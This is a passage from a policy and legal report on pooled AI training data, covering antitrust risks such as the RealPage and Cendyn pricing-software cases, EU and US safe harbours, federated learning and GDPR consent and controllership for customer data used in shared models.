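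Reports that compare a firm's costs and prices with the industry average can have both good and bad effects. They give firms with above-average costs a reason to become more efficient, but they also give firms with below-average prices a reason to raise them. An AI model shared by competitors could give them both kinds of advice, and it would be hard to limit it to advice about efficiency.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, by contrast, rival hotels on the Las Vegas Strip used Cendyn's pricing software without pooling their confidential data. Hotel guests argued that the hotels had kept room prices high by using the software. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The guests had not adequately alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another, and hotels could reject its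 recommendations.

On appeal, the guests no longer claimed that the hotels conspired with one another. They argued only that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade, and the appeals court disagreed. The ruling helps suppliers whose software uses each customer's own records and public prices. It helps data pools much less, and it does not protect hotels that have an understanding among themselves to follow a program's prices.

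### Information exchange under EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (a looser kind of coordination) that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy*, a note submitted to the OECD in June 2026, explains how this prohibition applies when competitors exchange information.

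A restriction by object is so likely to be harmful that the competition authority does not have to prove any effect on the market, although it must still examine the exchange's content, aims and context. Exchanges about current prices, production capacity, sales forecasts and the features of future products have all counted as restrictions by object. To prove a restriction by effect, the authority must show that the exchange was likely to appreciably harm competition, for example on price, quality or innovation.

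Proving that an information exchange harmed competition can be difficult. Norway's competition authority succeeded against three grocery groups whose staff collected one another's shelf prices several times a day, the OECD reports. Customers could see the same prices, but the exchange let each chain match a rival's price cut within hours, so none had much reason to cut prices. In Spain, however, a court rejected a case against cigarette makers that had received daily sales data through a wholesaler, partly because the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data.

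The Portuguese banks judgment confirmed that an authority can sometimes establish an infringement without proving anticompetitive effects, even when competitors have not agreed on prices. In 2019, Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks €225 million for exchanging information on credit spreads (the margins they add to a reference interest rate), risk variables and how much each had lent. It did not allege that they had agreed on prices. In July 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such an exchange can restrict competition by object if it is capable of removing uncertainty about competitors' future conduct.

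The information-exchange chapter of the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines expressly covers data pools. According to the European Union's note, the chapter defines information to include raw data, prepared data, and data processed into a meaningful result in any form. The chapter also covers exchanges through a third party. A firm can be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that a supplier would pass its sensitive data to competitors and accepted that risk.

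EU courts also presume that a firm which receives a competitor's sensitive information and stays in the market will use that information. The firm can rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or reporting it to the authorities. A pool member would struggle to distance itself publicly while still using a model trained on the pooled data.

According to the guidelines, sharing data can help firms develop new products, and some pools are useful only if they cover much of the market. A pool that restricts competition may therefore be lawful if it brings real efficiency gains, the benefits to consumers outweigh the harm, the restriction goes no further than necessary, and substantial competition remains. Restrictions by object rarely meet these conditions. An exchange that is necessary and proportionate to an otherwise lawful collaboration falls outside the ban altogether,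 which could protect many research pools.

### Three pools compared

Under these rules, pools of protein structures, bank fraud records and current rents carry quite different antitrust risks, even if they use the same training method.

| | Protein structures | Bank fraud records | Current rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the data could reveal about a rival | Which drug targets it is studying | Little about its prices, if loan terms and fees are left out | What it charges now |
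| What members use the model for | Choosing molecules to make | Deciding which payments to stop | Setting rents |
| Likely risk of collusion | Low | Low, if the pool keeps to fraud | High |

Protein structures don't help drug companies predict each other's prices, and a better model of how drugs bind could benefit patients. But structures can reveal which drugs a company is developing. If it has measured dozens of molecules attached to one protein, it is probably developing a drug against that protein. Competitors who found out might avoid that disease or speed up their own work. The EU's list of sensitive information includes plans to enter a market, so members should be careful when discussing which structures to include or hold back for testing.

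Banks that pool fraud records are mostly helping one another stop criminals. The European Union's note gives similar examples of useful exchanges, such as online marketplaces sharing information about sellers of counterfeit goods. The danger is that banks gradually start using the pool for other purposes. If they added credit spreads or their ratings of ordinary borrowers, the exchange would start to look like the one in Portugal.

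A shared fraud score could also weaken competition if every bank had to refuse the same customers, leaving them unable to switch to another bank. Banks can reduce this risk by each setting its own score for blocking payments. They cannot rely much on sharing only old data to reduce it, because fraudsters change their methods. The European Commission also raised concerns about an Irish pool for detecting false car-insurance claims, but over the exclusion of competitors rather than collusion.

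A pool of current rents is much harder to defend. It contains the prices on which landlords compete, and they use the model trained on it to set those prices. In the EU, an authority could well treat the exchange as a restriction by object. In the US, the per se rule would apply if plaintiffs proved that landlords had agreed to align their rents. Otherwise, the case would probably fall under the rule of reason. Landlords could argue that better pricing fills empty flats sooner, but they would have to explain why they need pooled rents to do this, since the RealPage settlement still allows software to use a landlord's own records and public asking rents.

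### Whether federated learning changes the answer

None of these cases involved federated learning, so arguments about it must start from general principles. The best argument in its favour is that competitors never receive one another's records. With secure aggregation, even the operator cannot see any individual member's update, so its staff have much less information to pass on. RealPage's pricing advisers, who help landlords choose settings and set rents, could have done less harm if they had seen less data.

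Federated learning may also help a pool with a legitimate purpose show that it shares no more than necessary. If five drug companies can train an accurate model without revealing the structures of their compounds, copying all the structures to a common server looks excessive. This could matter under both the EU's necessity test and the American rule of reason.

A shared model can steer competitors' prices even if each firm keeps its own records. If each landlord had trained RealPage's models on its own computers and the results had been averaged into one model, that model could have given much the same recommendations. The U.S. Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage defines training as any process of analysing data to create or adjust a model, with no exception for data that stays with its owner. The EU's broad definition of information could also cover model updates, depending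 on what the updates reveal and how firms use the model.

Federated learning can also make violations harder to find. RealPage's monitor can inspect the company's code and ask for documents on how it trains its models. In a federated pool, a monitor would have to check each member's records separately to verify, for example, that every lease was at least 12 months old.

Federated learning reduces the antitrust risk of pooling protein structures and fraud records, where the main worry is that competitors will learn sensitive facts. It does little to reduce the risk of pooling current rents, where the main worry is what members do with the finished model.

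### Safeguards and their limits

Many firms that handle competitors' data use a clean team, a small group of people who may see the sensitive material but have no part in setting prices or planning products. They pass on only what their colleagues need. Clean teams work well for preparing a data pool, since someone has to inspect the data and fix problems. But a small biotech may not have a scientist to spare, and team members eventually change jobs and take what they know with them. A clean team also cannot prevent harm from a pricing model trained on the pooled data if the rest of the firm uses it.

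Old data reveals less about what rivals will do next, but how old it must be to be safe depends on the market. The EU's guidelines suggest that information may count as historical if its age is several times the average contract length in the industry. For flats with 12-month leases, that means several years, so data that meets the 12-month minimum in the RealPage settlement might still be too recent in the EU. In a market where prices change every day, much newer data could be safe. Age helps less when costs and demand barely change, because last year's figures are a good guide to this year's.

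Aggregation hides individual firms' data in totals or averages, and it works better when a pool has 20 members than when it has three. But it is less reliable than competition authorities once thought. The OECD cites theoretical work by Awaya and Krishna showing that firms could sustain near-perfect collusion with only aggregate sales figures if they could infer from them what their rivals were doing. RealPage's settlement bars it from showing landlords other owners' private data in its pricing software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", except for some old survey data.

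Leaving out price data is the simplest safeguard, and probably the most useful for pools that do not need prices, but it is not sufficient in every industry. A landlord who knows a rival's building is full can guess that the rival will not cut its rents, and a manufacturer that knows a competitor's costs can estimate how low that competitor's prices could go. A pool should therefore exclude any field that would help members predict one another's decisions, including occupancy, planned capacity and customer lists where these matter.

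Using only public data is safer still, but the meaning of "public" varies. In its proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, the U.S. Department of Justice accepts that a paid subscription does not by itself make information nonpublic. Under the European Union's stricter note, information is not readily available if the cost of collecting it deters other firms.

Cutting off only some firms from shared price data can backfire by raising margins. In an Australian petrol market that the OECD describes, margins rose after one retailer lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals could still use. The retailer could no longer react quickly to its rivals' prices, which in effect committed it to charging more.

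Members that use a shared model to make commercial decisions also need limits on its use. Each firm should set its own goals, be free to reject the model's advice, and run the model only on its own and public data. These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it, since even non-binding recommendations can influence prices. The OECD notes that safeguards count as evidence but do not give firms immunity, so a pool with an excellent compliance policy can still break the law if its members end up coordinating. Proposed US safe harbours could give some pools more legal certainty.

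## Antitrust rules on access, market share and safe harbours

A data pool can harm competition even if its members never coordinate their prices. When most of an industry joins, outsiders may be unable to compete without the pool's model, and the members decide who gets it. Members may also stop developing rival models.

Car insurance shows how much a firm can lose when it is excluded from a data pool. Suppose one driver in ten costs an insurer €2,000 a year in claims and the others cost €500 each, so the average is €650. Insurers that share claims records can tell the two groups apart and offer careful drivers a policy for little more than €500. An insurer without the records has to charge everyone at least €650. Careful drivers then move to its competitors, and it loses up to €1,350 a year on each customer it keeps.

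Whether a joint project slows innovation depends on how likely the firms are to succeed alone. Suppose five firms each try a different approach to a problem, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent, so the public loses if they all give up their own projects for a joint one with a 50 percent chance. But if each firm has so little data that its own chance is only 5 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 23 percent, and the joint project is more likely to succeed.

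### When a pool has to admit outsiders

The leading EU judgment on access is the European Court of Justice's *Asnef-Equifax v Asociación de Usuarios de Servicios Bancarios (Ausbanc)* (2006), about a Spanish register of borrowers. Lenders supplied details of their customers' debts, including unpaid loans, outstanding balances and guarantees. Spain's competition tribunal authorised the register for five years, provided that it was open to any financial institution for a fee and did not reveal who the lenders were. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the authorisation, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the EU court for guidance.

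The court ruled that such a register does not, in principle, have the effect of restricting competition if it meets three conditions:

- The market is not highly concentrated.
- Users cannot identify the lenders.
- All lenders can use the register on non-discriminatory terms, in practice as well as in law.

A lender that can't tell reliable borrowers from risky ones has to charge all of them for the risk. With a shared credit register, it can charge reliable borrowers less. Customers can also switch lenders more easily, because their own bank is no longer the only one that knows their record. But a lender without access to the register would know less than its rivals, and newcomers would find it harder to enter the market.

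A pool that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal. A court would have to examine its actual and potential effects, and could still find that the benefits outweigh the harm.

The European Commission later raised similar concerns about Insurance Link, a claims database run by the trade association Insurance Ireland. The association's members cover 90 percent of the Irish motor insurance market, according to The Irish Times' *EU accepts Insurance Ireland commitments to close cartel investigation* (2022). In June 2021, the Commission took the preliminary view that Insurance Ireland had arbitrarily delayed or in practice denied non-members' access, making it harder for insurers, particularly those from other EU countries, to enter the Irish market.

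The Commission closed the case in June 2022 by making the association's promises legally binding for ten years. The European Commission's *Antitrust*, a press release, lists them:

- Insurers can use the database without joining the association.
- The criteria for access are fair, objective and transparent, and the same for Irish and foreign applicants.
- An independent officer handles applications within a set time, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.
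- Fees depend on costs and usage.

The case ended in commitments, so it did not establish that Insurance Ireland had broken the law. It is still a useful template for a large data pool, especially because it covers delays in granting access as well as refusals. A firm that waits two years for access to a model may lose the customers it needed the model to win.

Neither case means that every pool must be open. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *When talking things through is the problem not the solution* that, under the Commission's guidelines, competitors outside an exchange may be at a significant disadvantage when the information is strategically important and covers a large share of the market. Irish insurance claims data seems to meet both conditions.

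The case for compulsory access to the drug companies' protein structures is weaker. Their joint model beat the public models in the companies' own test, but an outsider can still look for drugs without it. The case would be stronger if the joint model's lead grew and most large drug companies joined the pool.

The US Supreme Court ruled on a pool of news in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). Member newspapers supplied their local stories to the agency and received one another's. The agency's bylaws let members make it much harder for their direct competitors to join, and the court held that this broke the Sherman Act. The agency could still choose its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant competed with an existing member.

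### Whether only contributors should get the model

Many consortia give the model only to firms that helped train it. This seems fair to the members, since otherwise a firm could withhold its data and still get the model the others built. The rule may still exclude competitors unfairly, depending on which firms are allowed to contribute.

An established insurer can choose whether to share its years of claims data, but a new insurer has none to share because it has no customers yet. A strict rule that only firms contributing data may use the shared model would therefore keep out the firms most likely to bring new competition.

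A pool could admit companies that have too little data by accepting money for the shortfall. If each member supplies 4,000 protein structures and a small company has only 1,000, the company could pay for the missing 3,000 at a published price. A price based on what the structures cost to produce would compensate the members, but one based on how much the newcomer would suffer without the model could be high enough to keep it out.

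Technical requirements can also exclude firms. A small biotech may be allowed to join a drug consortium but be unable to reserve 16 expensive chips for a month. Letting it use the finished model through hosted software would largely solve that problem.

But if access is too cheap, firms would have less incentive to contribute data. A reasonable compromise would be to give members the model first, perhaps for a year, and then offer it to others for a fee. A fixed head start that everyone knows about would be easier to defend than delays that members decide case by case.

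### The EU exemption for joint research

Smaller pools in the EU have more freedom to exclude outsiders. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* exempts joint research agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call this a block exemption because it covers a whole category of agreements without a separate decision on each. The exemption runs until 30 June 2035.

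Joint training should usually count as research under the regulation, which covers systematic study and experiments to gain know-how about products, technologies or processes. Firms can set up a joint team, give the work to a third party or divide it among themselves, so both central training and federated learning could qualify.

If the members are competitors, their combined market share must not exceed 25 percent when they sign the agreement if they are to qualify for the safe harbour. Four firms with shares of 4, 5, 6 and 7 percent qualify because their total is 22 percent, but a fifth with 6 percent would raise it to 28 percent. A pool that admits new members later would presumably have to repeat the calculation.

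Deciding which market to measure is the difficult part. Under the regulation, the relevant market consists of products and technologies that the research could improve or replace. If that market is software for predicting protein structures, the drug companies are probably not competitors in it, and the limit does not apply. If it is medicines for a particular disease, the limit could matter. For example, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda all sell drugs for Crohn's disease, and their combined share of that market may well be more than 25 percent.

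The software market seems the better choice for a general model of how drugs bind. The regulation's preamble gives research that is "not closely related to a specific product" as an example of work that needs no market-share limit. Banks with a joint fraud model would find this harder to argue, because the model directly improves payment services they all sell.

The exemption lasts as long as the research does. According to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023), if the members exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the resulting products first go on sale in the EU. After that, it applies while their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and for two calendar years after the year they first exceed that limit.

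These periods suit a new machine or medicine better than an AI model. Members may retrain a model every few months, so it could be unclear when the research ends. They may also use the model only inside their own companies and never put it on sale.

The regulation's main condition is that every member gets full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use, as soon as they are available. This would probably rule out the equal-gain contract that Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose, at least the version that gives members models of different quality. It is also doubtful whether TuneLab's partners have full access, because they use its models through hosted software.

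Members who contribute more can receive money instead. In the earlier two-firm example, the smaller firm could use some of its gain from full sharing to pay the larger one. Under the regulation, such payments must not be so high that they effectively prevent access.

If members exploit the results separately, each must also give the others any existing know-how they cannot do without. This probably doesn't oblige drug companies to hand over their secret structures, because a finished model runs without its training data.

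The whole agreement loses its exemption if it fixes prices, limits output or stops members from doing unrelated research, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*. But members may limit the fields in which each of them uses the results, for example by confining one company to antibodies.

The European Commission had also considered requiring firms that competed in innovation to show that at least three other comparable research efforts existed. It dropped this proposal but kept the power to withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts innovation. Members of a pool can make withdrawal less likely by staying free to develop their own models and join other pools.

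A pool above the 25 percent limit isn't presumed illegal, but its members have to assess it on its own facts. The limit fits fairly well with the judgments on access. Outsiders usually have alternatives to a small pool, so its members can refuse to share their model. A pool that covers most of an industry may fall outside the exemption, and open access is then one of its best defences.

The exemption also does not protect exchanges of sensitive information that the research doesn't need. The guidelines contain no safe harbour for information exchange, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023). The Commission reasons that even firms with small market shares can do significant harm by exchanging sensitive information, and that the exchange can't be undone.

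### US guidance since 1996

The United States once had a safe harbour designed for exchanging data. It came from policy statements for health care that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first issued in 1993 and revised in 1996. Hospitals and other providers could exchange survey data on prices and costs without expecting a challenge if they met conditions that ICLE (the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank) summarises:

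- An independent third party collected the data.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed, and none supplied more than 25 percent of the data.
- The results appeared only in aggregated form.

The cap on each contribution makes sense for published averages, because an average reveals a good deal about one hospital's prices if that hospital supplies 80 percent of the figures. There is less reason to apply it to protein structures. In a pool of 20,167 structures, no company could supply more than about 5,000, so one that offered 8,000 would have to hold some back. That would weaken the model without doing much to prevent collusion.

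Broader guidelines on collaborations between competitors followed in 2000. Under these, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. This did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, such as price-fixing, or collaborations that amounted to mergers. The guidelines also had a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it, much like the test that the European Commission later dropped.

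The agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023 and the general guidelines in December 2024. They said the general guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a note from the law firm Wiley. They also objected that the safe harbours had no basis in the antitrust statutes. ICLE replies that a safe harbour only tells firms how the agencies plan to use their resources and doesn't change the law.

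ICLE is right about this, but the old conditions had other weaknesses. Three-month-old rents are still a good guide to current ones when most leases last a year. The conditions still matter because courts consider similar facts. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, said in a speech that courts have considered how recent the exchanged information is and how far the firms have aggregated it.

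On 23 February 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. In its announcement, the FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed attention, and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. Comments were due by 24 April. The agencies were still updating the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no draft appears to have come out by early December.

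### What US firms can use in the meantime

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the joint projects it covers under the rule of reason, even if a plaintiff argues that they are illegal per se. Congress passed the original version for joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993.

The act also limits damages for members that notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement. A plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can normally recover three times its losses, but these members are liable only for the actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. Notification also makes the members' names and the project's general aims public.

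The act covers collecting, exchanging and analysing research information, which describes a protein-structure pool quite well. It doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research doesn't reasonably require. Firms in a covered project can still lose in court if the project harms competition more than it helps.

Before going ahead with a plan, firms can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2020, the Justice Department told Avanci that its platform for licensing 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition. An important safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents separately. A data pool could similarly leave its members free to sell or license their own data elsewhere.

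A letter holds only while the description it is based on remains accurate, so a pool that later adds members or prices may need another one. A letter also doesn't stop customers, competitors or state governments from suing. This matters because states can continue a case after the federal government has settled, as some did against RealPage.

Without a safe harbour, members need good evidence that their pool helps. ICLE describes how American Airlines and JetBlue lost a case over their joint venture. The airlines lacked reliable evidence for the benefits they claimed, and could have achieved those benefits in less restrictive ways. A drug consortium would want to show how much better its joint model is than the best model each company could train alone.

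### Proposals for new safe harbours

ICLE's comment to the agencies contains the most detailed proposal for AI data pools. It would restore the general 20 percent market-share limit, allow 25 percent for joint research and add a two-year grace period like the EU's. It would also create a separate safe harbour for data sharing, with no market-share limit.

| Safe harbour | Market-share limit | Other main conditions | Status |
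|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care statements | None on combined share | Independent collector, old and aggregated data, at least five contributors | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| US guidelines of 2000 | 20% combined | No price-fixing or disguised mergers | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| EU research exemption | 25% combined, for competitors | Full access to results for all members | In force until mid-2035 |
| ICLE's proposal for joint research | 25% combined | Two-year grace period for successful projects | Proposed |
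| ICLE's proposal for data sharing | None | Four conditions on who runs the pool, what it contains and who has access | Proposed |

The data-sharing proposal goes further than EU law, although ICLE presents the EU as an example of clear rules. ICLE argues that competition in AI depends mainly on model design, computing and training methods, and that small firms can use open models and buy data. This argument is more convincing for general chatbots than for specialised models. The drug companies' models, for example, outperform public ones because of private data.

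Other groups want less detailed rules. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* urges the agencies to cover AI and information sharing but warns them against being too prescriptive. General principles would leave the agencies room to adapt, but a firm deciding whether to join a pool may learn little from them.

None of ICLE's conditions limits how much personal data a pool may use. Privacy groups generally favour data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. Antitrust authorities may not be the right bodies to enforce data minimisation. In Asnef-Equifax, the EU court left questions about sensitive personal data to data-protection law.

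A new exemption from Congress seems unlikely. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance or business review letters. They were asked about agreements between AI companies to slow down for safety reasons, so their views are only indirect evidence about data pools. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want exemptions for such agreements, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

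One of the Chamber's experts also warned that the law may not let safety benefits make up for weaker competition. Drug companies can avoid this problem because better medicines are the kind of benefit that competition should produce.

### ICLE's four conditions and protein structures

ICLE's data-sharing safe harbour would require an independent administrator, aggregated or anonymised data, no current prices or business plans, and non-discriminatory access. The drug companies' pool is a good test of this safe harbour because it carries little risk of price-fixing, so a well-designed one should allow it.

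The pool run by Apheris meets the requirement for an independent administrator because Apheris is neutral. TuneLab might not meet it, because Lilly chose the company that runs the training.

It is much less clear whether the data counts as aggregated or anonymised. A protein structure contains no personal details to remove, and a list of atoms can reveal which target a company is studying even if the company's name is removed. Averaging the structures would make them useless for training, because the model has to learn from each one.

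The companies could reply that they share only model updates, which the server averages. But if the condition applies only to those updates, a federated pool of current rents would also meet it, although that pool is far more dangerous than theirs. If the condition instead applies to the training records, it excludes almost every useful AI pool. The agencies would do better to ask what members can learn from the model and how they will use it.

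The ban on sharing business plans causes a similar difficulty, because recent chemical structures can reveal a company's current projects. To reduce this risk, members could withhold structures from active projects until they have published their patents, but the model would then learn less about the newest chemistry.

The pool would probably fail the access condition today, because only the companies that train the model receive it and the rules for joining are not public. ICLE does not specify whether "access" means using the finished model or having a fair chance to join. If a fair chance to join is enough, the consortium could comply by publishing its admission criteria and letting companies with little data pay to make up the shortfall.

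The consortium might not need the data-sharing safe harbour if its market share fell within ICLE's 25 percent limit for joint research, which has no open-access condition. But its lawyers would again have to decide whether to measure its share of prediction software or of medicines. The agencies could help by including a worked example of a jointly trained model in the new guidelines.

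## Consent and privacy of the customers whose data is pooled

Sales records, support tickets and payment records contain personal details, unlike protein structures. A firm that pools them lets other firms benefit from information about its customers, who rarely hear about the pool and usually have no contract with it.

### Following one record

Suppose a woman buys a sofa on credit from a furniture shop. The shop keeps her address, emails and payment history in a vendor's customer-management software. The vendor trains a model on records from thousands of shops to predict which customers will pay late. A rival furniture shop then uses the model to decide who gets credit.

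| Step | Who decides | What the customer hears | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the sofa | She and the shop | The shop's privacy notice | The notice does not mention AI training |
| The shop stores her record with the vendor | The shop | Perhaps that the shop uses software suppliers | The contract lets the vendor do more than store the record |
| The vendor trains a shared model on it | The vendor, unless the shop opts out | Usually nothing | The vendor treats the shop's agreement as if it were hers |
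| A rival shop uses the model | The vendor and the rival | Nothing | The model influences decisions she never expected her data to affect |

A shop cannot consent for its customers by accepting a vendor's terms. Under EU law, consent must be a free, specific and informed choice by the customer herself, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A line in the order form about sharing data "with partners to improve services" would probably fail this test, because she cannot tell from it who will train which models on her data.

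Consent is most likely to fail at the third step. The shop can usually opt out but has little reason to think about doing so, and the customer has no opt-out setting.

### Vendors that train by default

HubSpot, which pools data by default, and Atlassian both address their notices to the companies that use their software. A person named in a Jira ticket would not normally receive a notice, even if the ticket describes a complaint she made.

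LinkedIn told members in the EU, the UK and several other places that from 3 November 2025 it would use their profiles and public posts, but not their private messages, to train AI that generates content. Members could opt out, but this would not undo earlier training. LinkedIn relied on its legitimate interest, a legal ground that does not require consent.

When few customers look at their settings, the default largely determines whose data is pooled. If 95 percent of customers never open the settings page, a pool that is on by default gets data from at least 95 percent of them, and one that is off by default gets data from at most 5 percent. A high participation rate in a pool that is on by default is therefore weak evidence of what customers want.

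### When the customer is a business

A wholesaler that records its sales calls in a vendor's software may help train a model that a rival uses to choose which deals to pursue. EU privacy law gives the wholesaler little protection because it covers people and not companies. It does cover the names and emails of the wholesaler's staff, and information about a sole trader usually counts as personal data.

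The wholesaler has to rely on its contract and trade secret law. It may also have promised confidentiality to others. A consultancy that has agreed to keep a client's plans confidential could break that agreement by leaving a training setting on, even if the vendor removes all personal names.

Small firms are badly placed to negotiate better terms. *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)*, by Sweeney, Barker and Shank, reports that about 74 percent of US manufacturers have fewer than 20 employees, and proposes shared AI projects for such firms. It argues that these projects have to protect business processes as well as the privacy of employees, clients and customers. For a small firm using standard software, a clear notice and a setting that is off by default would probably help more than a right to negotiate.

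### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties according to who decides why and how to use personal data. A controller makes these decisions, joint controllers make them together, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf.

When a furniture shop stores its customer records with a vendor, the shop is the controller and the vendor is its processor. If the vendor uses the records to train a model for its other customers, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, even if it is only a processor under the contract.

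Consortium members that jointly choose the data, the model and its purpose are probably joint controllers. They have to agree who informs people and who answers their requests, but people can exercise their rights against any member. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, advises in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that organisations should settle these roles before they process any data.

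Firms that exchange data without a common project may be separate controllers. The EDPB's chair took this view in a letter about a plan to make Google share search data with rival search engines (Talus, 2026). Google and each recipient would separately have to meet all of a controller's obligations.

### Finding a legal ground

A controller can rely on consent, but many firms prefer legitimate interest. The EDPB sets three conditions for it:

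- The interest is lawful, clearly defined and real.
- The firm needs the personal data to pursue it.
- The rights and interests of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

The EDPB gives an AI system for detecting fraud as an example of a possible legitimate interest. A pool for that purpose should therefore meet the first condition fairly easily, but it must still meet the other two.

The second condition limits how much data a pool may use. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the purpose, training on personal data is not necessary. A late-payment model may need the amount the sofa buyer borrowed and the dates she paid, but it is unlikely to need her emails.

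The third condition depends a good deal on what people expect. A bank's customers probably expect it to look for fraud in their own payments. Fewer would expect the bank to train a model with five competitors, and fewer still would expect a furniture shop to do so. The EDPB also warns that using financial data to develop a model may seriously affect people. A privacy notice helps set expectations, but a paragraph deep inside one may not change them.

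Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a shop that collected a customer's address to deliver a sofa can later use it only for a compatible purpose, unless she consents or a law permits the use. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the two purposes, the kind of data and the likely consequences for her. The European Data Protection Board tells authorities to expect some detail about a model's functions and whether the developer intends to sell or distribute it. "Improving our services" therefore seems too vague a purpose for a pool that gives its model to the shop's competitors.

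Data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects has stricter protection. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that if a firm collects a mixed set of data and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item can make processing the whole set unlawful unless an exception applies. This is a serious problem for pools of emails and support tickets, because a customer may mention an illness while asking for a refund.

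One member's mistake can also create work for the others. If personal data remains in the finished model, the EDPB expects a firm that uses the model to check that the developer processed that data lawfully, which should include checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. In a large pool, most firms would have to rely on the others' warranties.

### When data counts as anonymous

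Firms often replace names with codes before they share data, a step lawyers call pseudonymisation. The firm can keep a key that links each code to a person. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so whether it applies to a recipient without the key depends on whether the coded records count as anonymous for that recipient.

The EU's top court dealt with this question in EDPS v SRB, a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies.

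Coded data can be personal data for one holder but not for another, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a summary of the ruling from the Court of Justice of the EU. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had sent coded comments to Deloitte. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. But the SRB could identify those people and had to tell them about the recipient before it sent anything. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

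In a data pool, coding can therefore reduce the operator's duties without reducing the member's. A bank that sends coded payments to an operator still has to tell its customers where their data is going, even if the operator could never identify them.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, also assess each recipient separately. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* shows how hard this can be with genetic data. A hospital can refuse to give a data set to a patient's relatives, but someone else could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient.

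A model can also contain personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities have to consider both direct attacks on the weights and ordinary queries to the model. The next section covers measured leakage of this kind. A model that only one company's staff can use may need less testing than one open to the public. A pool's model falls in between, since every member has access and some may have a motive to extract rivals' data.

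### Training locally is still processing

Firms that use federated learning still need a legal ground to train on personal data. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, expressly including its use, so a hospital that trains a model on patients' scans is processing personal data even if the scans never leave its servers.

Sending out model updates may be another act of processing personal data, depending on what the updates reveal. An update from a clinic with 50 patients is more likely to reveal something about an individual patient than a securely aggregated total from 20 hospitals is. No rule treats all model updates as anonymous, so a pool would need evidence that its own updates are.

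Pool members may also share responsibility for one another's training. In 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them. Pool members that agree on a common model and training plan could be joint controllers for a similar reason. A neutral operator that only follows their instructions is more likely to be a processor.

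Federated learning strengthens the legal case for a pool, particularly on necessity. In a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, an adviser to the Court of Justice argued that local registers are preferable to a central one if they work adequately, even if they are less effective. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites this opinion but elsewhere refers to less intrusive methods that work "just as effectively". If federated training is slightly less accurate than central training, the firms should accept the loss under the adviser's test but could argue for a shared server under the EDPB's wording.

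### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules, in November 2025. One new article would have allowed firms to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Member states opposed this article in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that includes a version of the article.

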